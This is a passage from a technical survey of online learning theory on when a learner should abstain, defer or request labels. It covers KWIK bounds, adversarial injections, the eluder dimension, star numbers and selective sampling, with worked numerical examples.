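2. If they disagree and no mistakes are left, abstain.
3. Otherwise, calculate the worst-case future cost of predicting yes and being wrong, of predicting no and being wrong, and of abstaining. Choose the option with the lowest cost.
4. After a mistake or an abstention, remove the hypotheses that the label contradicts. After a mistake, also reduce k by one.

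Suppose ten threshold rules remain and one mistake is left. The table gives the future cost for different splits, not counting the current round.

| Rules in minority and majority | Cost after following the majority and erring | Cost after abstaining | SOA.DK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 0 | 3 | predicts |
| 3 and 7 | 2 | 3 | predicts |
| 4 and 6 | 3 | 2 | abstains |
| 5 and 5 | 4 | 2 | abstains |

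After a mistake, the learner has to enumerate the remaining rules, which takes few abstentions only if few rules remain. Abstaining preserves the spare mistake but helps little if most of the rules survive.

No deterministic learner has a better worst case than SOA.DK. For 1,000 thresholds, the exact value equals the general bound when no mistakes are allowed and is well below it when one or more are allowed.

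| Mistakes allowed | General bound on abstentions | Exact worst case for thresholds, mistakes and abstentions together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 1 | 63 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |

SOA.DK doesn't use the labels of inputs it predicted correctly, so an imitator could run it if the demonstrator watched and stepped in only to correct mistakes. That would save the demonstrator some effort, but they would still have to watch every round.

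A small allowance of mistakes doesn't always help. Suppose there are infinitely many inputs and the true rule answers yes to at most three of them. With three mistakes allowed, the learner can answer no to every new input, memorize the exceptions, and never abstain. With only two allowed, Zhang and Chaudhuri show that no finite number of abstentions is enough. If the true rule is a threshold that can lie anywhere in a continuous interval, no finite number of mistakes and abstentions is enough.

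### A price on each abstention

Cortes and colleagues assign a loss to each abstention instead of capping the number of mistakes. In the simplest version of their model, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a fixed loss c. The learner chooses among K experts, each of which combines a prediction rule with a rule for when to abstain. Over T rounds, its regret against the best expert is at most √(2(c² + 1)T log K), where log is the natural logarithm here and below. With ten experts, c = 0.2 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 219.

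But a regret bound doesn't limit the best expert's own loss. If an adversary sends so many hard inputs that the best expert always abstains, that expert's loss is 2,000 and the learner's may reach 2,219. With a fixed penalty per abstention, the adversary can therefore increase the learner's loss by sending more hard inputs.

### Injected inputs and a known distribution

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced the setting that Blanchard and colleagues later studied. An adversary injects inputs into a stream of random draws, and only abstentions on the random draws count against the learner. The learner can't count these "wrongful" abstentions itself, because it never finds out which inputs were injected.

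Letting the learner abstain on injected inputs without penalty makes sense if those inputs are attacks or oddities that the system should not answer. It makes less sense when a human has to handle the inputs the learner declines. If 5,000 of 10,000 inputs are injected, the learner may hand over all 5,000 and still meet its guarantee.

The model makes a large difference for thresholds on an interval, where the KWIK bound is infinite. A learner that abstains only between the known yes and the known no nearest the threshold never errs. Of the first n genuine draws, only the two nearest the threshold, one on each side, could fall in the gap left by the others. Since every order of the draws is equally likely, the newest is one of those two with probability at most 2/n. Injected inputs can only narrow the gap. Adding these probabilities over 10,000 rounds gives an expected total of fewer than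 20 wrongful abstentions. The adversary can still force endless abstentions by injecting inputs ever closer to the threshold, but those abstentions don't count against the learner.

The same cautious learner fails if the true label is yes on two separate intervals and genuine draws rarely land in one of them, because it keeps abstaining in case a new input belongs to an interval it hasn't seen. Goel and colleagues suggest predicting whenever the nearest labeled inputs on both sides have the same label. A wrong prediction then reveals a new interval or a new gap, so there can be at most as many mistakes as intervals. Allowing a couple of mistakes thus reduces wrongful abstentions from a potentially unlimited number to one that grows only like log T.

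The result extends to every class of finite VC dimension d if the learner knows the distribution of genuine inputs. The algorithm tracks the probability that the version space shatters k fresh draws, meaning that its hypotheses can label them in every possible way. It starts with k = d and moves to the next smaller k each time this probability becomes tiny. It makes on the order of d² log T mistakes and about d wrongful abstentions. Heinzler's thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrects some inaccuracies in the proofs and adds an analysis of thresholds with noisy labels.

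Goel and colleagues conjectured that d² could be reduced to d, and Blanchard and colleagues proved it by tracking all the shattering probabilities at once. Let ρₖ(V) be the probability that V shatters k genuine draws, with ρ₀ = 1. The weighted shattering potential is

Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + βρ₁(V) + β²ρ₂(V) + … + β^d ρ_d(V),

where β is a number the designer chooses. For each input, the learner calculates what Θ would be if the label were yes and if it were no. It abstains if both values exceed three quarters of the current Θ. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value, so a mistake leaves it with the smaller one, at most three quarters of what it had.

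For thresholds, for example, Θ = 1 + βp, where p is the probability that a genuine draw falls in the disagreement region. An input splits the region in two, and the values of Θ for the two parts can both exceed three quarters of the original only if p is below 1/β. So while the region is large, the learner guesses, and each wrong guess reduces Θ substantially. It abstains only when the region is so small that a genuine draw would rarely land there, which suggests that the input was injected.

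Mistakes are limited because Θ starts at (1 + β)^d or less and never drops below 1. The learner abstains only if the new input, together with random draws, forms unusually many shattered sets. A genuine input is itself a random draw, so k draws plus the new input are k + 1 draws, and the potential already gives sets of that size β times as much weight as sets of size k. A genuine input therefore triggers a wrongful abstention with probability at most 2/β.

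For T = 10,000 and d = 4, the guarantees are as follows.

| β | Mistakes, at most | Expected wrongful abstentions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 128 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 160 | 0.2 |

Allowing another 32 mistakes cuts the wrongful abstentions by a factor of ten. The limit on mistakes holds on every run, and both limits hold even if the adversary reacts to what the learner does. The cautious learner is sometimes the better choice, though. For thresholds, where d = 1, it makes no mistakes and fewer than 20 wrongful abstentions, while setting β to 10,000 allows up to 32 mistakes and two wrongful abstentions. The potential has the advantage of working for every class of finite VC dimension.

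### When the learner doesn't know the distribution

A learner rarely knows the distribution of genuine inputs, and it can't simply estimate that distribution from past inputs because the adversary may have injected most of them. Goel and colleagues handled an unknown distribution for classes of VC dimension 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles. Their bound on mistakes plus wrongful abstentions is of order √(T log T) for a fixed number of dimensions, far more than the log T they had for a known distribution.

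Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that most of this gap is unavoidable. Their construction uses a tree whose nodes are the inputs. Each rule answers yes along one path from the root to a leaf and no everywhere else, which gives a class of VC dimension 1. For 10,000 rounds, every node has 100 children, and the rounds are divided into 100 blocks of 100. In each block, the inputs are random children of the next node along the true path. The one child that continues the path is labeled yes, and the other 99 are labeled no. One block, picked at random, consists of genuine draws, and the adversary injects the inputs in the other 99 blocks.

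If the learner abstains, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the block is the genuine one and the abstention is wrongful. If it answers no to an unseen child before the yes child has appeared, it has about a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong. Either way, its errors grow in proportion to √T. A learner that knew the distribution would recognize the genuine block and could abstain freely on new inputs in the other 99 blocks.

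The first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension came the same month, February 2026. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, assume that the adversary fixes its injections in advance. Their method runs a separate learner on each of many sets of past rounds that might be genuine, then combines the learners' recommendations. At least one of these sets is genuine, and the combination does nearly as well as the learner that uses it. Apart from factors of d and log T, mistakes grow like T^(3α) and wrongful abstentions like T^(1−α), where the designer picks α between 0 and 1/3. With α = 1/4, both grow like T^(3/4). They also proved that, for any α between 0 and 1, some adversary can force either about T^α mistakes or about T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions. With α = 1/2, this lower bound is about √T, which left a gap between √T and T^(3/4).

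Blanchard and colleagues then closed it with a potential based on the inputs seen so far. They call a set of past inputs shattered if its labels could be changed in every possible way while all other labels stayed fixed. The potential adds up a weight for every shattered set. It uses totals rather than proportions because an adversary could inject many copies of an input whose label is already known, making the proportion of unresolved inputs tiny without resolving any of them.

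The learner applies the same three-quarters rule as before. Appending an example can now raise the potential, but only slightly, so mistakes can't be frequent. The random order of the genuine draws again limits wrongful abstentions. Only a few inputs in any history would cause an abstention if they came last, and the newest genuine draw is unlikely to be one of them. The final algorithm gives older inputs more weight, which removes a factor of log T.

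This gives the balanced rate of √(dT), which is 200 for T = 10,000 and d = 4. The rate describes how errors grow, so 200 isn't a predicted number of errors. Here, Blanchard and colleagues' explicit limit on mistakes is about 1,220, or 12% of rounds, and their matching lower bound is only about 0.2 errors. With a million rounds, the limit falls to about 1.4% of rounds. The result settles the growth rate, but the bounds are too far apart to give much idea of how many errors to expect in a run of 10,000.

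### Adversaries that react

The argument from random order works only if the injected inputs stay the same when the genuine draws are reordered. An adaptive adversary reacts to earlier draws, so a different order would lead to different injections. The adaptive case is closer to imitation learning, where the learner's own actions influence what it sees next.

Blanchard and colleagues give a partial answer for classes with finite "reduction dimension", which limits how many different smaller classes can result from fixing a few labels. Linear classifiers have this property, and for them the trade-off between mistakes and wrongful abstentions has the right dependence on the number of rounds T, up to powers of log T and of the number of input dimensions p. But the bound on wrongful abstentions contains a factor of p⁵ log⁵ T. When T = 10,000, log⁵ T alone is about 66,000, so, leaving constants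 aside, the bound exceeds the number of rounds and guarantees nothing.

It isn't known whether a learner that doesn't know the distribution can handle adaptive injections for every class of finite VC dimension. Most of the algorithms that do have guarantees are impractical, since computing the potentials typically takes time exponential in d.

### Labels after abstentions

Yu and Blanchard, like Blanchard and colleagues, also consider "censored" feedback, in which the learner sees the label if it predicts but not if it abstains. Their guarantees still hold with little change. Blanchard and colleagues' algorithm for a known distribution needs no change, because it updates its version space only after a mistake and ignores every other label.

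This algorithm needs to see the label after it predicts, but an imitator that can ask a human sees the label only when it defers. Those are the labels this algorithm ignores. The cautious threshold learner doesn't have this problem, because it already knows the label whenever it predicts.

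## What property of a hypothesis class decides how often the learner must defer?

The VC dimension measures how hard a hypothesis class is to learn in the PAC model, and the Littlestone dimension does the same for mistake-bound learning. Each is a single number that depends only on the class. In 2008, Li, Littman and Walsh left open whether a similar dimension yields KWIK bounds. For yes-or-no labels without noise, the eluder dimension gives the best possible KWIK bound exactly. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) introduced it for a different problem, in which an agent tries actions to find the most rewarding one. The name comes from an imagined "eluder" who wants to keep showing the agent poorly understood actions for as long as possible.

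### The eluder dimension and the KWIK bound

Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, study a version for two-valued rules. Pick a base rule f from the class. The inputs x₁, …, x_m form an eluder sequence for f if, for every i, the class contains a rule fᵢ with

fᵢ(xⱼ) = f(xⱼ) for all j < i, but fᵢ(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ).

In an eluder sequence, f's labels on the earlier inputs never determine its label on the next one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest eluder sequence over all base rules. With the four threshold rules and h₄ as the base, the inputs 2, 3, 4 form an eluder sequence because h₁ differs from h₄ on 2, h₂ agrees with h₄ on 2 but differs on 3, and h₃ agrees with h₄ on 2 and 3 but differs on 4.

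The KWIK learner abstained three times on this same sequence. That is no coincidence, because the best KWIK bound for noise-free yes-or-no labels always equals the eluder dimension. This follows from the definitions in two steps:

1. No learner can guarantee fewer abstentions. Suppose the adversary sends an eluder sequence in order, with labels from f. When xᵢ arrives, f and fᵢ both fit every label so far but disagree on xᵢ, so a learner that may never err has to abstain.
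2. Enumeration never needs more. It abstains only when surviving rules disagree, and since there are only two labels, one survivor must then differ from the true rule on the current input. That survivor agrees with the true rule on every input where the learner abstained before. The inputs on which the learner abstains therefore form an eluder sequence for the true rule.

Zhang and Chaudhuri's extended Littlestone dimension at zero mistakes is also the same number. When the learner is allowed no mistakes, the only path that matters in the adversary's tree is the one on which the learner always abstains. The inputs along that path are an eluder sequence for the rule at its end, and any eluder sequence can form such a path. This holds for infinite classes as well as finite ones.

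The number of rules in a class is a poor guide to its eluder dimension. Suppose a clerk secretly picks some of the 20 boxes on a form and approves the form if an odd number of those boxes are ticked. There are more than a million such rules, called parities, but Li, Foster and colleagues show that their eluder dimension is at most 20. If the clerk approves a form with boxes 1 and 2 ticked and rejects one with 2 and 3 ticked, a form with 1 and 3 ticked must be approved, because box 2 counts twice and cancels out. The learner abstains only on forms that no such combination of earlier forms can produce, and there can be at most 20 of these. A more natural rule is to approve a form only if certain boxes are all ticked, but a KWIK learner may have to abstain more than a thousand times to learn it.

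### Stars and thresholds

Two other measures help explain why a class has a large eluder dimension. The first, the star number, comes from research on active learning, where the learner chooses which inputs from a pool to have labeled. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) showed that the star number largely determines how many labels such a learner needs in the worst case. A set of inputs is a star if, for each input, some rule differs from the base rule at that input and agrees with it on all the others. The star number is the size of the largest star. An eluder sequence requires fᵢ to agree with the base rule only on earlier inputs, so a star is an eluder sequence in any order.

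For the threshold dimension, fᵢ must instead differ from the base rule on xᵢ and on every later input. The table gives all the measures for two classes, thresholds and "singletons", each with 1,000 rules over 999 inputs. The singleton class has 999 rules that each output yes on a single input, plus one rule that outputs no on every input.

| Measure | Thresholds | Singletons |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 1 | 1 |
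| Littlestone dimension (best mistake bound) | 9 | 1 |
| Star number | 2 | 999 |
| Threshold dimension | 999 | 2 |
| Eluder dimension (best KWIK bound) | 999 | 999 |

The largest star for thresholds consists of the two inputs on either side of the base rule's cut. Thresholds are therefore hard for a KWIK learner only when the inputs arrive in an unhelpful order, while singletons can be hard in any order. Both classes have VC dimension 1 and Littlestone dimension at most 9, so a designer could not predict the 999 abstentions from either dimension.

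Li, Foster and colleagues proved that a large eluder dimension always comes from one of these two patterns. If S is the star number, T the threshold dimension and E the eluder dimension, then

max(S, T) ≤ E ≤ 4^max(S, T).

The lower bound holds because stars and threshold sequences are both eluder sequences. The upper bound comes from drawing a line between every two inputs in an eluder sequence. The line between xᵢ and a later input xₖ is red if fᵢ agrees with the base rule on xₖ, and blue if it differs. A group of inputs joined only by red lines is a star, and a group joined only by blue lines is a threshold sequence. Ramsey's theorem guarantees that a long enough eluder sequence contains a group of any chosen size whose lines are all one color. For example, any eluder sequence of six inputs contains a star of three or a threshold sequence of three.

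The eluder dimension is finite exactly when the star number and threshold dimension are both finite, but it can be exponentially larger than either. Li, Foster and colleagues used a random construction to prove that for every N there is a class with eluder dimension N whose star number and threshold dimension are at most on the order of log N. If both are small, a KWIK learner is guaranteed to stop deferring eventually, but this may take exponentially long.

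In two or more dimensions, all three measures are infinite for linear classifiers, which label inputs yes on one side of a line or plane and no on the other. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, use points on a circle as an example. Even if every label so far is no, any new point on the circle might be the one exception, because some line separates it from all the others. A KWIK learner may therefore have to abstain forever. Linear functions with numerical labels avoid this problem because each label gives an exact equation for the unknown weights, while a yes or no only shows which side of the boundary the input is on.

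### Numerical predictions

Exact agreement is too strict a test when labels are noisy or small errors are acceptable. Russo and Van Roy therefore defined the eluder dimension at a scale ε. An input x is ε-dependent on x₁, …, xₙ if every pair of functions f and g in the class that satisfies

√(Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²) ≤ ε

also satisfies f(x) − g(x) ≤ ε. Otherwise it is ε-independent. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of the ones before it. Small differences add up in this definition. With ε = 0.1, two functions may differ by 0.05 on each of four earlier inputs, but a fifth such difference takes the pair over the limit.

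Li, Foster and colleagues use a variant that compares every function with a single base function instead of comparing arbitrary pairs. The variant is never larger than the original and can be much smaller. For a class of ten functions, it is at most 9, while the original can reach 45. It is also closer to the KWIK setting, where one true function produces all the labels.

| Class | Eluder dimension at scale ε |
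|---|---|
| N functions | at most N − 1 |
| Linear functions of d variables, weights of length at most R | of order d log(R/ε) |
| Generalized linear models, slope ratio r | at most of order r²d, times a logarithm |
| A single ReLU unit with d inputs | at least (R/4ε)^(d/2) |

The logarithm for linear functions arises because labels for small inputs leave the slope uncertain. Take the functions θx with an unknown slope θ between −1 and 1, and let ε be 0.001. The label of an input slightly above 0.001 does not determine the slope precisely enough to predict the label of an input twice as large. By doubling the input each time, an eluder can present ten inputs before reaching 1, each ε-independent of those before it. If labels were exact, the label of any nonzero input would determine the slope.

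Russo and Van Roy also proved a result that extends to noisy labels. Their method keeps every function whose squared difference from the best-fitting function, summed over past inputs, is at most β. The width at an input is the gap between the highest and lowest predictions among the functions kept. On any sequence of inputs, the number of inputs where the width exceeds ε is at most (4β/ε² + 1) multiplied by the eluder dimension at scale ε.

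This becomes a KWIK bound if the learner abstains whenever the width exceeds ε and learns only from the labels it gets on those rounds. But the bound can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate functions, each giving the probability that the answer is yes, and the learner must be within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence. Then β is about 21, and the bound allows roughly 8,500 abstentions for each unit of eluder dimension. With an eluder dimension of 10, that is 85,000 abstentions, or more than 20 years of cases at ten a day. This is an upper limit, and a better algorithm or analysis might lower it.

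Generalized linear models pass a weighted sum through a curve, which in the logistic model turns the sum into a probability. Russo and Van Roy's bound grows with r², where r is the ratio between the curve's steepest and flattest slopes. In the logistic model, r² is about 1,400 if the weighted sums range from −5 to 5, and about 30 million if they range from −10 to 10. Where the curve is flat, very different weights give nearly the same probability, so the learner can infer little about the steep part from labels there.

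Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, proved that some exponential growth is unavoidable for logistic models when both the range of the sums and the number of variables increase. They measure each function by its excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts than the true function. But the exponent in their lower bound is the smaller of the range and the number of variables, divided by 4,300, so the bound gives no reason to expect this growth to be a problem in a model with a few dozen variables.

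The same paper also proposes a "localized" eluder dimension, which only considers scales up to a small limit σ. It grows only like d log(1/ε) when the range is fixed. For sums between −5 and 5, the result requires σ to be about 0.0006 or less, so it applies only to a learner that is already very close to the truth. The localized dimension helps in the problems the paper studies, where an agent's early losses matter less as the number of rounds grows. It helps a KWIK learner less, because every abstention before the learner gets that close counts against it.

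### A single artificial neuron

The last row of the table is the most worrying for imitators built from neural networks. A ReLU unit, a common building block of such networks, outputs max(0, θ·x + b), where θ and b are adjustable weights. Li, Foster and colleagues' lower bound applies to a single unit. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 5^d, which is about 9.8 million for ten input variables.

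The proof uses a large set of well-separated directions. For each direction u in the set, there is a unit that outputs ε at u and zero at the others. If the true function is zero everywhere, a label at one direction gives no information about the function's values at the others. This construction is a star, like the singletons, so the order of the inputs doesn't matter.

The same construction shows that a KWIK learner would have to abstain on all 9.8 million inputs if its predictions must be accurate to within less than ε/2. At each new direction u, both the zero function and the unit for u fit every earlier label. They differ by ε at u, so no prediction is within less than ε/2 of both. A larger network can reproduce a single unit by switching off the others, so its eluder dimension is at least as large. If the hypothesis class consists of every function a network can represent, no useful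 KWIK guarantee is possible at this precision.

Foster and Rakhlin (2023) note in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* that the eluder dimension can be too pessimistic, and that a different algorithm does better for ReLU units. But their agent chooses its own actions and only has to find a good one. A KWIK learner must be right about whatever input comes next, so changing the algorithm doesn't help it.

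The lower bound is still weak evidence of how often a neural imitator would defer in practice. It requires millions of inputs pointing in well-separated directions, whereas a person's cases may be much more alike. It also assumes that a function with a tiny spike in one direction is as credible as any other, and a designer may have good reason to exclude such functions. The bound also depends heavily on the precision ε. For ten variables, relaxing ε from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the bound from 9.8 million to about 98.

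### When the inputs are random

If inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the disagreement coefficient is a better guide than the eluder dimension. For yes-or-no rules, it depends on the probability that the rules with an error rate of at most r do not all agree on a new input. The coefficient is the largest ratio of that probability to r, over all r above a chosen minimum. If the coefficient is 2 and every surviving rule has an error rate of at most 1%, an enumerating learner abstains on the next input with probability at most 2%.

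For thresholds on an interval, the disagreement coefficient is 2, because a rule with an error rate of at most r has its cut within probability r of the true cut, on either side. For singletons on 999 equally likely inputs, with a true rule that always answers no, the coefficient is 999, because each singleton errs on only one input but together they disagree about every input.

The coefficient can be much smaller under a different input distribution. Suppose one input accounts for 99% of draws and the other 998 share the remaining 1%. If we only consider error rates of 1% or more, the coefficient falls to about 1. The learner may never see most of the rare inputs, so it seldom has to abstain on them.

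*Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Foster and colleagues, 2020) extends the star number and disagreement coefficient to numerical predictions. It shows that the disagreement coefficient is bounded by the star number for every input distribution, and the star number by the eluder dimension. Sekhari and colleagues use the disagreement coefficient in place of the eluder dimension to limit label requests when inputs are independent random draws. An imitator whose actions influence its next inputs can't rely on that improvement, because its inputs are not independent.

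Eluder sequences can matter even when inputs are random. Hanneke and Xu studied learners that may choose any rule consistent with the data, even the worst one. Such a learner's error rate is guaranteed to fall exponentially with the number of examples only if the true rule has no infinite eluder sequence. For thresholds on the natural numbers, the error rate may fall only as 1/n, where n is the number of examples, although a better choice among the consistent rules achieves an exponential rate.

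### Policies and injected inputs

An imitator's hypotheses are policies, or rules for choosing actions. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025), a thesis by the 2021 paper's lead author, applies the two-valued eluder dimension to policy classes. It restates the equivalence with the star number and threshold dimension, and shows that some classes with a small eluder dimension have no compact representation as linear models. For example, parities over 20 boxes have an eluder dimension of at most 20, but a generalized linear model with an increasing curve would need at least 1,023 dimensions to represent them. However, Li bases most of the thesis's guarantees on other measures and leaves the eluder dimension's role in policy learning for future work.

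No known dimension determines the best achievable rates for streams that mix random and injected inputs. Edelman and Goel call finding one a central open problem. VC dimension alone can't determine these rates when the learner doesn't know the distribution, because thresholds and the tree-shaped class from Edelman and Goel's lower bound both have VC dimension 1, but errors must grow much faster for the tree.

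The star number does separate these two classes. It is 2 for thresholds and at least 99 for the tree with 100 children per node, because 99 children of the same node form a star. Edelman and Goel suggest two other candidates, the inference dimension and the certificate dimension, which capture structure the VC dimension misses. They prove that a finite inference dimension is enough for learning with abstention in this setting. But the inference dimension is infinite for linear classifiers in higher dimensions, and they don't know whether this reflects a real obstacle or only a limit of their method.

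## How does a learner decide which labels to request?

A KWIK learner receives a label whenever it abstains, so it needs no separate rule for requesting labels. But a learner that predicts on every round does need one. If the demonstrator has time to label only 1,000 of the next 10,000 cases, the learner must decide whether to request a label as each case arrives, without knowing which cases come later.

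A good query rule depends on how the labels are generated. In label-efficient prediction the labels can be arbitrary, so any predictable pattern of queries can fail badly. Helmbold and Panizza describe an adversary that makes the majority of experts right whenever the learner is about to query and wrong otherwise. A learner that follows the majority then errs on every round it doesn't query and never observes its mistakes. Learners that face arbitrary labels therefore decide at random whether to query. Selective sampling usually assumes that labels follow a probability model. Even if an adversary chooses the inputs, it can't choose the labels, so the learner can safely use a fixed test of its own uncertainty.

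### Random queries with a perfect expert

Suppose one of N experts is perfect. Helmbold and Panizza's simplest learner predicts with the majority of the experts that fit every label seen so far. If these experts disagree, it requests the label with probability p = L/T, where L is the number of queries allowed in T rounds. Whenever a requested label shows that the prediction was wrong, the learner eliminates at least half the remaining experts, which can happen at most log₂ N times. For each wrong prediction caught, an average of 1/p − 1 go unchecked. The expected number of unchecked errors is therefore at most (T − L) log₂ N / L.

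With 1,024 experts and 10,000 rounds, the upper bound is 990 errors for 100 queries and 90 for 1,000 queries. If L is at most N/3, an adversary can force any learner that follows the majority to make at least 2T/(9L) unchecked errors, or about 22 for 100 queries.

Errors must grow with T unless the learner can request nearly as many labels as there are experts. An adversary can have one expert answer yes and all the others no, and repeat this until the learner queries. It then reveals that the label is no, which eliminates only one expert. If the learner has some chance of never querying, the adversary makes the label yes instead, and the expected number of errors grows without limit. A learner whose expected errors stay bounded must therefore be ready to request N − 1 labels, the same number that enumeration needs for singletons.

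The learner can save some labels by querying more often when the experts are evenly split. If r is the share of remaining experts in the minority and M is the number of unchecked errors the designer will accept, Helmbold and Panizza set the query probability to

p(r) = log₂ N / (log₂ N + M log₂(1/r)).

With 1,024 experts and M = 90, the learner queries 10% of the time when the experts split evenly but only 1.1% of the time when a single expert disagrees with the rest. It can query less often in the second case because, if the lone expert is right, one label eliminates all the others.

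They also worked out the optimal play for a fixed number of labels. Suppose there are three experts, two rounds and one label, and the experts split two against one in the first round. The learner should query with probability 2/3. If the majority is right, a query leaves two experts and no labels, so the learner has to flip a coin in the second round, and the expected number of errors is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. If the minority is right, the learner errs only when it doesn't query, which happens with probability 1/3. The expected number of errors is the same in both cases, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one over the other. Under optimal play, expected errors are proportional to T − L, the number of rounds minus the number of labels, so with three experts, one label and 100 rounds they come to (100 − 1)/3 = 33.

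### A fixed budget and no perfect expert

When every expert sometimes errs, the learner can't discard an expert after one wrong answer. The 2005 algorithm of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues reduces the expert's weight instead. *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, sets out the method for a budget of m labels in T rounds:

1. Start by giving every expert a weight of 1.
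2. In each round, pick an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and make the same prediction.
3. Flip a coin that lands heads with probability m/T, and query the label if it does.
4. After a query, multiply the weight of each expert that was wrong by exp(−ηT/m), where η = √(2m log N)/T. If there was no query, leave all the weights alone.

The factor T/m in the last step makes up for the labels the learner didn't see. With 1,000 labels in 10,000 rounds, each observed error counts as ten, so on average the learner's estimate of each expert's total loss is correct. With 16 experts, η is about 0.0075, and an expert loses about 7% of its weight each time a requested label shows it was wrong.

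The learner requests m labels in expectation, and its expected regret is at most T√(2 log N / m). The textbook also proves that for any learner with m labels, there is a problem on which its regret is at least 0.0384 T√(log₂ N / m). The table gives both bounds for 16 experts and 10,000 rounds.

| Labels | Regret is at most | Worst-case regret is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,355 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 745 | 24 |
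| 10,000 | 235 | 8 |

The upper and lower bounds on regret grow at the same rate, but the upper bound is about 30 times larger. Halving the regret bound takes four times as many labels. The bound on average regret per round depends on the number of labels, m, but not on the number of rounds, T, so 1,000 labels limit the average to about 7.4 percentage points whether the run lasts 10,000 rounds or a million. The average can approach zero even if the number of labels grows only slightly faster than log T, though very slowly.

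The lower limit arises because a small bias is hard to detect. Suppose one expert always says yes and the other always says no, and the labels are yes with probability either 50.8% or 49.2%. After 1,000 labels, any learner has at least a 28% chance of favoring the wrong expert. Over 10,000 rounds, this gives an expected regret of about 44. Choosing the 1,000 rounds cleverly doesn't help, because every label is equally informative.

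These limits apply to regret averaged over the learner's coin flips. A bound that holds with 95% probability is much weaker. For 16 experts, 1,000 labels and 10,000 rounds, the textbook's version allows a regret of about 6,100. The guarantees improve if the best expert makes few errors. With a perfect expert, regret falls roughly in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m, where m is the number of labels, as it does for Helmbold and Panizza's learner.

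An imitator that asks before acting can do better still. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* studies a learner whose queries reveal the best action in advance, so it makes no error on the rounds when it asks. Even if it gets no feedback on other rounds, its regret is at most 2T² log N / m² once m is large enough. For 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, 2,500 queries give a bound of about 89, compared with 471 for a learner that sees the label only after acting. The bound is lower because the best single expert still errs on some of the queried rounds, which offsets some of the learner's own errors elsewhere.

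### Querying when the votes are close

A learner that requests labels with a fixed probability wastes labels on rounds when the experts nearly all agree. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven reduce this waste by looking for the lowest query probability that still guarantees the standard regret bound of a learner that sees every label.

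With a perfect expert, the learner queries with probability 1/log₂(1/r), where r is again the minority's share. It always queries when the experts split evenly, half the time when the minority is a quarter, and a tenth of the time when the minority is 1 in 1,024. In the last case, finding that the majority was wrong leaves only 1 in 1,024 of the experts, which is equivalent to ten halvings. The learner catches one such error in ten on average, so the average is one halving per error. The expected number of errors is therefore at most log₂ N, just as if the learner had seen every label. When all the remaining experts agree, the learner doesn't need to query.

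When no expert is perfect, the learner uses weighted votes. If x is the share of the total weight behind yes, the learner only needs to query with probability 4x(1 − x) + η/3, capped at 1. The learning rate η sets how sharply the weights fall. For 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, the best rate is about 0.047.

| Weight behind the leading answer | Query probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 38% |
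| 99% | 6% |
| 100% | 2% |

The expected regret is at most √(T log N / 2), or about 118 in this example, which is the same bound as for a learner that queries every round. The number of labels depends on the gap between the best expert and the others. If the best expert's expected loss is lower than every other expert's by at least Δ in every round, the learner needs about √T/Δ² labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million rounds and Δ = 0.1, that is about 100,000 labels, a tenth of the rounds. For 10,000 rounds and the same Δ, the formula gives 10,000 labels, one for every round. In the worst case, any learner that keeps its regret near √T must query a fixed fraction of all rounds, because the regret with m labels can't fall faster than T/√m.

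### The margin of a linear rule

The Perceptron, a classic algorithm for learning linear classifiers, keeps a weight vector w and predicts yes or no according to the sign of w·x. If it is wrong, it adds x to w when the correct label was yes and subtracts x when it was no. The size of w·x is called the margin, and a smaller margin means a closer decision. In their 2006 paper on linear classification, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues query the label with probability b/(b + |w·x|), where b is a constant the designer chooses. With b = 1, the learner always queries at a margin of 0, half the time at 1, and a tenth of the time at 9.

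The analysis uses the same kind of balance as the voting rule. The learner is less likely to catch an error it makes confidently, but it gains more when it does. Suppose some linear rule classifies every input correctly. When the learner catches an error at margin |w·x|, its update reduces the squared distance from w to a suitably scaled version of the correct weights by at least 2(b + |w·x|). Multiplying this bound by the query probability gives 2b, so the expected reduction from an error is at least 2b at any margin.

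If inputs have length at most 1 and the correct rule separates yes from no with a margin of 0.1, the ordinary Perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes. The selective version with b = 1/2 makes at most 100 mistakes in expectation. A similar bound applies when no linear rule is perfect.

The analysis gives no such bound on queries, and one version of the algorithm, which adjusts b automatically, has a minimum query rate. With its parameter set to 1 and inputs of length 1, it queries at least half the time. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues tested the algorithms on 40,000 Reuters news stories, with a yes-or-no task for each of the 50 most common topics. They tuned every version to reach the same accuracy. The basic version requested about 60% of labels and the self-adjusting one about 74%. A "second-order" version, which also accounts for how earlier inputs were distributed, requested about 9%. They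 suggested that this version might achieve larger margins but had no clear explanation for its lower query rate.

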